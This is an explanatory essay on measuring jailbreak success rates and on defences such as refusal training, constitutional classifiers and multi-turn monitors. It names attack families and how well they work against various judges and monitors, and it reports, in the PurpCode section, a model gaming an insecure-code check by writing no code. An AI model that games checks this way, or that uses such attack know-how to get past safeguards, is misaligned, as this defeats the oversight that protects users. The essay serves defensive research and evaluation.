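The foot-in-the-door attack succeeded 94% of the time and CodeMimicry 96.25%, each in its own paper. These figures don't show that the two attacks are about equally strong, because the studies used different requests, target models, judges and numbers of attempts, all of which affect the success rate.

In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue that two such rates can be compared only if both estimate the same thing and each measures it accurately. They give an example in which the rates did not estimate the same thing. One study reported that varying the sampling settings worked on 89% of requests to Llama-2-13B-Chat, compared with 31% for a suffix found by automated search. But the first method picked the most promising of 392 replies to each request, while the second had a single reply.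 A request with a 1% chance of producing a harmful reply on each attempt would produce at least one in 392 attempts about 98% of the time.

Test requests also differ in how harmful they are. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a set of 160 supposedly harmful requests, many of which models had answered without any jailbreak. Some asked for things like tips on using adult dating apps. Of the ten requests about political activities, only one clearly broke OpenAI's policy, seven were borderline, and two were plainly acceptable. Answering an acceptable request raises the reported success rate even though the model has done nothing wrong.

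Success rates also depend on the model version. The most readable form of CodeAttack worked almost twice as often on the June 2023 version of GPT-4 as on the November one.

### Ten attempts at a 5% chance

Suppose the model trained to refuse film spoilers reveals one in 5% of attempts. Over ten independent attempts, the chance of at least one spoiler is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Two studies of the same model and question could therefore report 5% and 40%, depending on whether they score each attempt separately or count any success in ten.

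For a set of requests, the result also depends on how the chance of success varies between requests. In each row below, the average chance per attempt is 5%.

| Chance of success per attempt | At least one success in ten attempts |
|---|---|
| 5% for every request | 40% |
| 10% for half the requests, zero for the rest | 33% |
| 100% for one request in twenty, zero for the rest | 5% |

Chouldechova and colleagues observed this effect in Llama-2 chat models. Raising the temperature, which makes token choice more random, left the average success rate of a single attempt at about 20%, except at the highest temperatures. But it gave more requests a small chance of success instead of almost none, so the success rate over 49 attempts rose.

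Real attempts also affect one another, because earlier refusals stay in the conversation and attackers reword their prompts in response to each reply. Attempts are close to independent only when the attacker sends the same text in a new conversation each time.

Plain repetition is therefore a useful baseline. Chouldechova and colleagues sent the 160 requests unchanged to Llama-2-7B-Chat, 50 times each at a high temperature, and got at least one successful reply for 83% of them. In an earlier study of the same requests, the best of 17 jailbreaks reached 88% with about 50 attempts, and many stayed below 60%. The comparison is rough because the judges differed and some of the requests were harmless, but it suggests that many elaborate attacks gained little over asking repeatedly.

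### How judges err

A judge can miss real successes or count failures as successes. If a is the true success rate, t the share of real successes the judge recognises, and f the share of failures it wrongly counts, the expected reported rate is

t × a + f × (1 − a).

If two models each have a true success rate of 50%, and the judge is right about 80% of the replies from each, their reported rates can still differ. If the judge counts 90% of successful attacks and 30% of failed attacks on the first model as successes, the reported rate is 60%. If it counts 76% and 16% on the second, the reported rate is 46%. The 14-point gap comes entirely from the judge's different errors on the two models. False alarms matter most for robust models. With a true rate of 1%, a judge that counts 90% of successful attacks and 5% of failed ones as successes reports a rate of nearly 6%.

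*What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) compared eight automated judges on the same 1,040 replies, which Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B had written under a suffix attack. By the first author's labels, the attack succeeded 4.2% of the time on Llama-2 and 5.0% on Llama-3. One judge put the rates at 4.4% and 1.9%, mainly because it missed Llama-3's answers to requests for misinformation. Another put them at 3.5% and 7.7%, mainly because it flagged refusals that mentioned bombs or weapons. A paper's choice between these two judges could therefore change which model it reports as safer.

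The success rate also depended on the threshold. When one judge scored replies from 1 to 5, counting scores of 3 and above as successes gave a rate of 4.6%, while counting only 5s gave 1.3%. Larger differences between attacks were more reliable. Removing the refusal direction from the models had a far higher success rate than the suffix attack under all eight judges.

Many studies don't state what their judge should count as harmful. Of the 76 papers that Wan and colleagues reviewed, five developed their own definition of harm and 23 gave none. Most of the others relied on a definition from earlier work or on whatever criterion the judge model applied.

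A language-model judge that is accurate on one kind of reply may be inaccurate on another. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports that many judges performed close to random guessing on outputs from attacks or models unlike those used to validate the judges. A judge validated on ordinary prose might therefore misjudge an answer spread through a program.

### Apparent successes with little usable content

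The simplest automated judge searches a reply for stock refusal phrases and counts any reply without them as a success. This can be misleading. In *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) tried to reproduce a jailbreak that translated requests into Scots Gaelic and had a reported success rate of 43% on GPT-4, but the full replies they got were mostly vacuous or incoherent.

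The StrongREJECT judge gives a refusal zero. It gives any other reply one rating from 0 to 1 for how specific it is and another for how convincing it is, then averages the two. To test it, its developers had five people rate 1,361 replies to 17 jailbreaks. Searching for refusal phrases overrated the replies by an average of 0.48 on the same scale, and a widely used GPT-4 judge overrated them by 0.21. StrongREJECT and the HarmBench classifier were each off by about 0.01. The phrase search also tended to rank the jailbreaks in the wrong order.

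Souly and colleagues suspected that jailbreaks were making the models less capable, so they tested 37 jailbreaks in two settings where refusal was not a factor: harmful requests to a model without safety training, and harmless exam questions to GPT-4o. In both, the jailbreaks that best prevented refusals tended to produce worse answers. An attacker who could choose the best of the 37 jailbreaks for each request would still nearly always have obtained a top-scoring answer from the aligned models.

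### The jailbreak tax

Even a specific and convincing answer can be wrong, and checking harmful instructions takes expertise. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, avoided this difficulty by making models refuse questions with known answers. They used a system message or fine-tuning to make models refuse maths or biology questions, or reworded maths problems to be about subjects such as bombs, which set off a model's existing refusals. They then jailbroke the models and marked the answers. The jailbreak tax is the share of the original accuracy that is lost:

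tax = (original accuracy − accuracy when jailbroken) / original accuracy.

If a model normally gets 90% of the questions right and a jailbreak lowers this to 60%, the jailbreak tax is one third. The calculation includes only questions that the jailbroken model answers, so refusals don't affect the result.

The loss of accuracy varied widely among the eight attacks. Planted examples largely preserved accuracy on Llama 3.1 70B, although in one test they got the model to answer fewer than 20% of the biology questions. PAIR, which repeatedly rewrites the request, reduced accuracy on maths by up to 92%. The rewriting may have changed some of the questions, although the researchers tried to prevent this. PAIR was still among the most effective attacks by StrongREJECT's measure, which scores how convincing answers are, not whether they are correct.

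Nikolić and colleagues found that larger Llama models did not lose less performance when jailbroken. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, found that stronger Claude models did lose less. Across 28 jailbreaks and five biology benchmarks, the average loss fell from 33.1% for Haiku 4.5 to 7.7% for Opus 4.6 at its highest reasoning effort. The two results are compatible, because 19 of the 28 jailbreaks used ciphers, some of which stronger models could decode but Haiku couldn't. Zhu and colleagues also tried ten ways of asking each question and kept the best result for each jailbreak.

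The loss was larger when the model had to work as an agent. In a preliminary test of nine jailbreaks, a version of Opus 4.6 without refusal training lost an average of 40% of its score on open-ended biology tasks, compared with losses of 8% to 15% on the question-and-answer benchmarks.

### Disguised requests and code

These results suggest that success rates for disguised requests overstate the danger most when the target model is weak. Weaker models gave confused replies to the most disguised versions of CodeAttack, and a judge that looks only for refusals would count those replies as successes. Stronger models can decode the request with little loss, so developers shouldn't rely on disguise to degrade the answer.

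The model doesn't need to decode a readable request inside a half-written program, so this kind of jailbreak may reduce the accuracy of its answers less than one that encodes the request. The study by Nikolić and colleagues can't confirm this, because none of its eight attacks used a programming format.

The closest evidence comes from the CodeJailbreaker results for programs written from a description. When models didn't refuse a disguised request, their replies still failed to match the malicious description about 18% of the time. For explicit requests, the failure rate was about 14%, so most of it is present even without a disguise.

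### Multi-turn attacks under equal conditions

*MT-JailBench*, released in May 2026, compared five multi-turn attacks on 159 HarmBench requests. The researchers first ran each attack with its original settings and judge, allowing up to 50 exchanges with the target model. They then limited every attack to ten exchanges, with at most three retries per turn and no restarts. Separately, they required three different language-model judges to agree on each success. The table shows the results for GPT-4o.

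| Attack | Original settings and judge | Equal budget | Three judges agree | Both controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of Attack | 92.5% | 80.5% | 49.1% | 44.7% |
| X-Teaming | 87.9% | 71.7% | 72.6% | 59.8% |
| Foot-in-the-door | 86.8% | 79.3% | 17.6% | 17.6% |
| Crescendo | 74.2% | 79.3% | 64.8% | 67.3% |
| ActorBreaker | 64.8% | 30.8% | 43.4% | 19.5% |

Crescendo rose from fourth place to first. Foot-in-the-door fell from third to last almost entirely because of the stricter judging, while ActorBreaker lost more from the smaller budget. Crescendo's rate rose by five points with fewer exchanges, so differences of that size may be chance. The ranking also depends on the target. On GPT-5, X-Teaming led with 25.2%, compared with 18.3% for Crescendo.

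The figures in the last column aren't the attacks' true success rates either. Requiring three judges to agree may reject some real successes, and a patient attacker can send more than ten messages. The controlled comparison mainly shows which attacks work well within that limit.

*MT-JailBench* tests which parts of an attack matter by dividing each attack into a general strategy, a prompt writer, a method for revising failed prompts, a rule for when to retry or stop, and a judge. The researchers started with Crescendo and replaced one part at a time with its counterpart from another attack. Replacing the prompt writer lowered success substantially, while replacing the revision method or the stopping rule had a more moderate effect. Crescendo and X-Teaming both adapt each prompt to the previous reply, which may explain their advantage over attacks that plan their prompts beforehand. The parts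 might have ranked differently if the researchers had started with another attack.

The researchers also compared two ways of varying an attack between runs. They reran Crescendo's prompt writer with the same strategy, letting random sampling vary the conversation, and ran X-Teaming's prompt writer with a new strategy each time. Success rose faster with Crescendo's prompt writer, but after enough runs the two were about equal. Much of the success of an attack that tries many strategies may therefore come from the number of runs.

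### How recent models compare

Researchers who run a model themselves can test it without any surrounding filters. Tests through a commercial service, such as those behind the GPT-4o and GPT-5 figures above, also measure any filters around the model, and it may be impossible to tell from outside whether the model or a filter stopped an attack.

*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) compared open-weight models' replies to the same 264 requests with and without a jailbreak. Across eight systems, unsafe replies rose from 11.08% to 18.65%. The increase averaged about 21 percentage points for the three smaller systems, while three of the five larger ones gave fewer unsafe replies under attack. Those three may be robust, but they may also have refused because they recognised the style of a jailbreak, or failed to understand the altered request. The automated judges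 also tended to label safe replies unsafe.

The benchmark has no multi-turn attacks, so its results don't measure escalation. One of its most effective categories was "wrappers and schemas". MLCommons, the consortium that runs the benchmark, keeps the exact attacks private, so readers can't tell how much of that category is code injection.

*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) reports July 2026 tests of commercial systems by the research organisation FAR.AI. FAR.AI looked for universal jailbreaks, which it defines as ones that succeed on more than 75% of requests in at least one of five areas, such as chemical weapons or cyberattacks. It tried 1,000 random combinations of known techniques and 500 combinations chosen by experts.

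| System | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 expert combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 |

The techniques included fabricated turns and code completion, but these totals combine them with the other techniques. Timm and colleagues also excluded attacks that adapt to the target's replies, such as Crescendo. The zeros therefore don't show that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol would resist a skilled attacker in a long conversation.

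*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) emphasises that zero successes also leave some statistical uncertainty, especially in small tests. If the 1,000 random combinations were a representative sample, up to about 0.3% of all combinations could still be universal jailbreaks, at 95% confidence. The techniques allow more than 100 million combinations, so 0.3% would be over 300,000.

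The figures from Zhu and colleagues are a developer's results for its own models. They measure how well a Claude model answers once a jailbreak has worked, not how often jailbreaks work. Most of the 28 jailbreaks don't get past the classifiers that Anthropic currently runs around its models, so a deployed system can stop many attacks even if the model would answer well without the classifiers.

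## Defences and what they cost

A model that refused every request would resist every jailbreak, but it would be useless. Evaluating a defence therefore means measuring both how many attacks it stops and how often it causes wrongful refusals of harmless requests. Even a low rate of wrongful refusals adds up, since a service that receives a million harmless messages a day and blocks 0.1% of them turns down 1,000 a day. Many defences also use extra computing power or delay the reply.

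Developers can change a model's training, add text to its context, or run separate checks on messages and replies. Training changes the weights, so its effects remain when someone downloads an open model, at least until they retrain it. Added text and separate checks work only while the operator's software runs the model.

### Training on conversations and code

Developers can partly close a gap in refusal training by adding examples of the missing inputs. Fine-tuning on CodeMimicry prompts weakened that attack somewhat, and training on many-shot attacks made one small model much more resistant to them. For escalation attacks, the training examples need to be whole conversations that end in a refusal, since the last message may look harmless by itself.

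Results from a code model suggest that leaving multi-turn jailbreaks out of training weakens the defence. In *PurpCode*, Liu, Diwan and colleagues (2025) trained a 32-billion-parameter model to refuse help with cyberattacks and to write secure programs. They generated about 6,500 multi-turn jailbreaks with the foot-in-the-door method, but used only single-turn prompts in the main training stage. The model resisted 93.9% to 99.6% of attempts with five single-turn attacks. It resisted 87.8% of attempts with the multi-turn ActorAttack, compared with 95.1% for Claude Sonnet 4. Liu and colleagues suggest that the single-turn training may explain the weaker result. Training a second model with multi-turn conversations included could test this explanation.

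### Ranking instructions by their source

Instruction hierarchy training teaches a model whose instructions to follow when they conflict. The developer's system message usually takes priority, followed by the user's messages and then text from tools, such as web pages and files. One training example might contain a system message that forbids spoilers, a user message that tries to cancel the rule, and a reply that still follows it. Another might contain a web page with a hidden command, and a reply that summarises the page without obeying the command.

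This training addresses prompt injection and attempts to override the system message. It offers less protection when a user expresses a forbidden request as a programming task, because the sources may not conflict. The model should refuse such a request whoever makes it.

The ranking also depends on the model's ability to tell who wrote each passage. Role confusion and code files with several authors make this harder. If the ranking is too strict, the model might ignore a file's style guide even when the user wants it followed.

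### Reasoning about the rules before answering

OpenAI's deliberative alignment teaches a model written safety specifications, then uses reinforcement learning to train it to apply them. The model can then reason through the rules before it replies. If a user asks it to complete a half-written program, it can first consider what the finished program would contain.

PurpCode adapts this approach to programming in two stages. In the first, called rule learning, a model writes several replies to each prompt with safety rules and notes on relevant programming weaknesses in its context. For example, if a prompt asks for code that loads a settings file, the notes might explain why one loading function is safer than another. Automated checks select the replies that are safe and correct. The researchers then fine-tune the model on those replies with only a short reminder of the rules in place of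 the detailed notes, so the model has to learn to recall the rules itself.

In the second stage, reinforcement learning rewards replies that pass the checks. With simple pass-or-fail rewards, the model learned that it could pass the check for insecure code by writing no code. Liu and colleagues therefore changed the rewards for secure-programming tasks to 1 for secure code, 0.8 for a refusal without code, and 0 for insecure code. Refusing still gets a higher reward on average when the model's chance of writing secure code is below 0.8. The training data also includes harmless security questions, which counteract this incentive because refusing them gets no reward.

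The researchers compared PurpCode with SafeCoder and ProSec, two earlier ways of training models to write secure code. All three started from the same 14-billion-parameter model.

| Measure | Original model | SafeCoder | ProSec | PurpCode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secure code on CodeLMSec | 39.6% | 97.9% | 52.1% | 98.4% |
| Working and secure code on CWEval | 48.0% | 20.0% | 56.0% | 52.0% |
| Harmless requests answered on XSTest | 86.8% | 23.2% | 87.2% | 96.8% |
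| Programming tasks solved on HumanEval+ | 79.9% | 48.8% | 82.3% | 82.4% |

SafeCoder scored within a point of PurpCode on CodeLMSec, but the model it produced answered fewer than a quarter of the harmless requests on XSTest. That model may have scored high on security partly by avoiding code altogether. CWEval is a stricter test because the code must also work. On CWEval, PurpCode improved on the original model by only four points, and ProSec did slightly better.

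PurpCode reduced wrongful refusals overall. Its 32-billion-parameter version answered 92.7% of harmless cybersecurity requests that look suspicious, more than Qwen3-32B (77.5%) but less than Claude Sonnet 4 (96.1%). Reasoning also takes time, which makes it poorly suited to tools that complete code as a programmer types. Attackers can also imitate the reasoning, as they did in the forged-reasoning attack.

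### Whether models only memorise known attacks

Safety training relies heavily on known attacks. A model may therefore learn to recognise those attacks without learning what makes the requests harmful. It would then refuse familiar jailbreaks but comply with new ones, and it would also refuse harmless prompts that resemble an attack.

Refusal examples in the context show something like this pattern. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Defense against In-the-wild Jailbreaking Attacks with Safety Context Retrieval*, tested three open models with an attack called Skeleton Key. It succeeded 53.4% of the time on average with no defence, 40.6% with a fixed set of refusal examples, and 42.5% when the examples showed the model refusing a different jailbreak. On the Qwen model, the fixed examples raised the success rate from 42.9% to 48.0%. Four examples of the model refusing Skeleton Key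 itself brought average success below 10%. Because these examples were in the prompt, the result is only indirect evidence about what models learn when training changes their weights.

Other results suggest that training can generalise beyond its examples. When Qi and colleagues trained a model to recover from harmful openings, attacks that use searched-for suffixes also became less successful, although the training data contained no such suffixes. PurpCode concentrated on Python, but its model also wrote more secure code in C, Java, PHP and Rust. The model resisted at least 95% of attempts with two search-based attacks that had not contributed to its training data. However, the comparison for those two attacks omits the original model, so the PurpCode model may have inherited some of this resistance from it.

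Models evidently generalize beyond the exact prompts they train on, but how far depends on the method and the attack. A direct test would be to leave a whole family of attacks out of training, then measure how well the model resists those attacks and how often it refuses harmless prompts in the same style.

Chen and colleagues accept that examples carry over poorly and try to supply the right ones quickly. Their method, safety context retrieval, starts with a pool of 50,000 harmful requests paired with refusals. When someone reports a new attack, the operator adds examples of the model refusing it. For each user message, a search program finds the most similar examples and places them in the context. For two of the three attacks tested, 8 to 16 new examples were enough for the search to find the right kind nearly every time.

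The operator doesn't need to retrain the model, and the researchers found no loss of performance on ordinary tasks, but each message requires a search and some extra text. The main weakness is that matching examples become available only after someone has noticed the attack.

### Classifiers for messages and replies

A provider can also leave the model unchanged and check its inputs and outputs. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes such a system, which Anthropic built to keep its models from giving detailed help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

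The developers begin with a constitution, a list of permitted and restricted kinds of content. Explaining school chemistry is permitted, for example, but helping someone acquire restricted chemicals is not. A model without safety training then writes requests and replies in each category. Other programs translate and paraphrase these, or rewrite them as jailbreaks, including long prompts and multi-turn conversations. The developers add harmless text to reduce wrongful refusals, then fine-tune two language models on the combined data.

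One of these models, the input classifier, reads the user's prompt and blocks it if it appears to seek restricted content. The other, the output classifier, reads the reply as the main model writes it. After each token, it estimates

p(the full reply is harmful | y₁, …, yₖ),

where y₁ to yₖ are the tokens written so far. If this probability rises above a set threshold, the software stops the reply. With a spoiler classifier, a reply could describe a film's cast and music without interruption, but the score should rise as the text approaches the final scene. Checking each token lets the user start reading at once, whereas a classifier that needed the full text would delay the whole reply.

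The output classifier helps against planted examples and escalation because it can recognise a harmful answer however the attacker obtained it. The input classifier helps block requests for replies the output classifier could not interpret.

Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype defence, with rewards of up to $15,000. They looked for a universal jailbreak, defined in this test as one method that gets detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions. In an estimated 3,000-plus hours, nobody got all ten answered with even half the detail an unprotected model would give. But the prototype also refused far more harmless requests than later versions did. A later version refused over 95% of jailbreak attempts held out of its training data, compared with 14% for the model alone, which is some evidence that it had not just memorised its training examples. It raised refusals on real traffic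 by 0.38 percentage points and computation by 23.7%. These acceptable increases were therefore measured on a different system from the one that faced the most demanding test.

### Judging a reply with its conversation

A reply can be hard to judge without the question. "It was the gardener" is a spoiler if the user asked who committed the murder, and harmless if they asked who planted the roses. Disguised requests exploit this, because the prompt can look harmless and the reply may make sense only when read with it.

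*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) therefore replaced the two classifiers with a single exchange classifier. It first checks the prompt alone, then repeatedly checks the growing reply together with the prompt. A request split into scattered pieces often becomes recognisable once the model starts to put them together. An input classifier worked well in this role without special training.

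People again tried to break each version, this time with eight weapons-related questions. The researchers counted an attack as high-risk if it drew answers to more than five questions with at least half the detail of an unprotected model's answers. The table gives compute use relative to the exchange classifier.

| System | High-risk attacks found | Rate per 100,000 attempts | Relative computing cost |
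|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 1.87 | 67% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 in 226,000 attempts | 0.88 | 100% |
| Two-stage exchange classifiers | 5 in 569,000 attempts | 0.88 | 19% |
| Two stages with activation probes | Lowest rate of the four | Lowest of the four | 2.5% |

The exchange classifier's rate was less than half the older system's, but it is based on only two attacks. At the older system's rate, 226,000 attempts would have produced about four attacks, and two or fewer would occur by chance about one time in five. The time needed to find an attack also favours the exchange classifier. Four attacks on the older system got all eight questions answered, after an average of 27 hours' work by the testers' estimates. Only one attack did so against the exchange classifier, and it took 100 hours. These results are consistent with context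 helping, though the two systems also protected different Claude models.

### Making the checks cheaper

The exchange classifier used about 50% more compute than the older pair. To reduce this, Cunningham and colleagues had a smaller classifier screen every exchange and pass anything suspicious to a larger one, which decides whether to block it. A false alarm from the smaller classifier therefore uses some extra compute but does not cause a refusal.

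The smaller classifier costs about a third as much to run as the larger one, and about 10% of traffic goes on to the second stage. The average cost per exchange is therefore

1/3 + 0.10 × 1 ≈ 0.43

of the cost of using the larger classifier for everything. Newer models and more efficient software account for most of the remaining reduction to 19%.

The final version adds a linear probe like those in the role-confusion experiments. The probe estimates the probability of harm from activations the main model has already computed, so it needs very little extra compute. During training, the researchers average its scores over neighbouring tokens so that one unusual word is less likely to set it off. The probe screens all traffic, and the probe and a separate classifier together make the final decision.

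In a trial on real traffic that did not affect users, this system flagged 0.05% of exchanges. Even if every flag were wrong, that would be 500 wrongful refusals per million exchanges, compared with roughly 3,800 extra refusals for the 2025 system. Anthropic's *next generation constitutional classifiers* reports that the system adds about 1% to the computation required. In over 1,700 hours of attempts, no tester found a method that got the model to answer all eight questions in detail comparable to an unprotected model's.

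Attacks that evade the checks may also make the model's answers worse. The researchers tested two attacks of the kind that had worked on the older system. Claude Opus 4's accuracy on difficult science questions fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one and to 49% with the other. The difference suggests that a better attack might preserve more of the model's ability.

These results concern weapons, where the developers can distinguish fairly clearly between allowed and forbidden requests. With a different constitution, the same method could cover cyberattacks, but wrongful refusals would probably be harder to avoid, because a security tester and a criminal may ask for the same code.

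### How much of the interaction a monitor covers

An exchange classifier has more information than one that reads only the reply, but an attack can span many exchanges. In their August 2026 review of multi-turn attacks, Li and colleagues use the term "observation scope" for the amount of interaction a monitor inspects.

| Observation scope | What the monitor inspects | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
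| Turn | The current message, reply and immediate context | A harmful request or answer in one place |
| Session | The full history of one conversation | Escalation, or a change of approach after refusals |
| Cross-session | Several linked conversations or branches of one | A search across parallel attempts, or a task split between conversations |

In the film example, a turn-level monitor might allow a question about how the director stages one scene. A session-level monitor could detect that the user has moved steadily closer to the ending. If the user asked about each scene in a separate conversation, a monitor would have to link the conversations to detect the pattern.

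Li and colleagues tested escalation and changes of approach, but only analysed how branching and split-task attacks work. The GTG-1002 campaign gives some practical support for that analysis, since Anthropic could use the attackers' accounts to connect their split tasks.

A monitor with a wider scope doesn't have to respond later. The review proposes that monitors update a risk score after every turn and alert someone once enough evidence has built up. The review also recommends measuring how early a monitor recognises an attack, because detecting an escalation after the final answer may be too late.

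Detection scores don't measure the drawbacks of wider monitoring. To link conversations, the provider must keep records and connect them to a person or account, which affects the privacy of harmless users too. A session monitor also needs a genuine record of the conversation, which the provider can get by storing the history on its own servers.

### Detection from gradients in long conversations

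Giving a detector the whole conversation doesn't guarantee a better result. Sheta, Deuja and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?*, tested this with GradSafe, a detector designed for single prompts. GradSafe adds the reply "Sure" to a prompt and computes the gradient, which describes how changes to the model's weights would affect the probability of that reply. Unsafe prompts tend to produce similar gradients in certain weights. The detector scores a text x by

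S(x) = cos(g(x), g_unsafe),

where g(x) is the text's gradient and g_unsafe is the average gradient for known unsafe prompts. The cosine is close to 1 when the two point in nearly the same direction.

To score a whole conversation, the researchers scored groups of consecutive user messages and kept the highest score. They first compared 537 jailbreak conversations written by people with 183 harmless conversations generated by a model. With groups of three messages, the AUC was 0.98. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless conversation, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

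They then replaced the generated conversations with 2,000 real ones from WildChat, a collection of chats with language models, and the AUC fell to 0.76. A threshold that had flagged 8.7% of the generated conversations flagged 90.9% of the real ones. The generated conversations were polite and mostly two turns long, which made them unusually easy to tell apart from attacks. Some of the WildChat conversations contained jailbreak attempts, so a few of the flags may have been correct, but that can hardly account for a rate above 90%.

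The table shows how the AUC changed with the number of messages in each group, using WildChat for the harmless conversations.

| User messages scored together | Human-written attacks, Llama 3.1 8B | Successful Crescendo attacks, Llama 3.1 8B | Human-written attacks, Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.81 | 0.50 | 0.56 |
| 3 | 0.76 | 0.31 | 0.57 |
| 7 | 0.74 | 0.30 | 0.55 |
| All | 0.74 | 0.32 | 0.59 |

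On Llama, adding messages made detection worse. Sheta and colleagues attribute this to dilution, in which harmless messages pull the combined gradient away from the unsafe direction. That explanation doesn't fit the Qwen results, where scoring everything together worked best, though it did not do much better than guessing.

GradSafe scored successful Crescendo conversations no higher than ordinary chats when given single messages, and lower when given longer groups of messages. It uses only the user's messages, but much of the harmful content in Crescendo comes from the model. Checking before the model replies is useful, especially if the reply could trigger an irreversible action, but the detector then can't use evidence from that reply. Even in its best setting on Llama, with the threshold set to flag 10% of harmless conversations, GradSafe caught only 51% of the human-written attacks.

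### A detector that compares turns

Dilution is less of a problem if a detector can learn which turns matter. *Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations* (Hu, Salih and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector with two levels. The first converts each turn separately into a numerical summary. The second compares the summaries, taking into account who wrote each turn and the order of the turns, and can return to individual words for more detail.

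This design also reduces computation. A standard language model compares every token with every other, so 24 turns of 256 tokens require about 6,144², or 37.7 million, comparisons in each layer. Reading the turns separately requires 24 × 256², or about 1.6 million, and comparing the summaries adds relatively few. In their main results, Hu and colleagues do not report the resulting delay in seconds.

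The researchers trained the detector on 98,626 conversations and tested it on 14,038 others, including 5,856 jailbreaks. It caught 92.1% of the jailbreaks and wrongly flagged 2.8% of the safe conversations. Claude Opus 4.7, given the same task, caught 78.3% and wrongly flagged 5.8%. When the researchers replaced the detector's second level with a plain average of the turn summaries, it caught only 75.6%. This suggests that averaging loses useful information about how the turns relate to each other.

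The comparison with Claude is less decisive than it looks from the numbers. The researchers work for Zscaler, a security company, and built the benchmark themselves, partly from generated conversations. They removed duplicates, but the training and test sets still share several kinds of attack and sources of harmless chats. Their detector was also trained specifically for this task, whereas Claude is a general model.

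The wrongful flags would also matter more in ordinary use, where jailbreaks are much rarer than in the benchmark. If one conversation in 1,000 were a jailbreak, then in a million conversations the detector would catch about 920 of the 1,000 jailbreaks and wrongly flag about 28,000 of the 999,000 safe conversations. Only about 3% of its flags would be correct, compared with 95.9% in the benchmark. It might wrongly flag a smaller share of safe conversations in ordinary use, because Hu and colleagues deliberately included some harmless conversations that resemble attacks. Even so, such a detector seems better suited to choosing conversations for a second check than to blocking them automatically.

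### Attackers who adapt

A fixed set of test prompts measures how well a defence stops attacks designed without that defence in mind. In real use, attackers can see which attempts fail and change their approach. In the In-Context Defense experiments, for example, refusal examples nearly stopped ready-made suffixes from working on Vicuna, but they helped much less when attackers searched for new suffixes with the examples in place.

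Reusing attacks on one system to test another is a partial solution. Student teams in an Amazon competition wrote conversations to make a smaller version of PurpCode produce insecure code. On 1,000 of these conversations, the 32-billion-parameter version wrote secure code 77.6% of the time, compared with 57.3% for Claude Sonnet 4. The test was harder for PurpCode than for Claude, since the students had targeted a smaller version of PurpCode. But the students could not adjust their prompts to the larger version, and the program that judged security had also supplied the rewards in PurpCode's training.

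Anthropic tested monitors that use a model's activations. The best one added a single layer's worth of computing and slightly outperformed a separate classifier that increased computing by about 25%. The test included prompts from people who had attacked other classifiers, but Anthropic still advised testing the monitors against attackers who adapt before taking the results at face value.

Even when attackers can adapt, a test's results depend on who takes part. In the reward programme for the two-stage classifiers, no single method got all eight questions answered in detail close to an unprotected model's, but expert testers outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for that system, with substantial effort and automated tools. Tests must also cover the software around a classifier. One apparent success against the 2025 prototype came from a fault in how Anthropic had deployed it.

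Testing cannot rule out a successful attack, but it can show how much time and skill one takes. On a hosted service, failed attempts also leave a record, which the provider can use to close accounts and retrain its classifiers. Someone attacking a downloaded model can practise in private for as long as they like.
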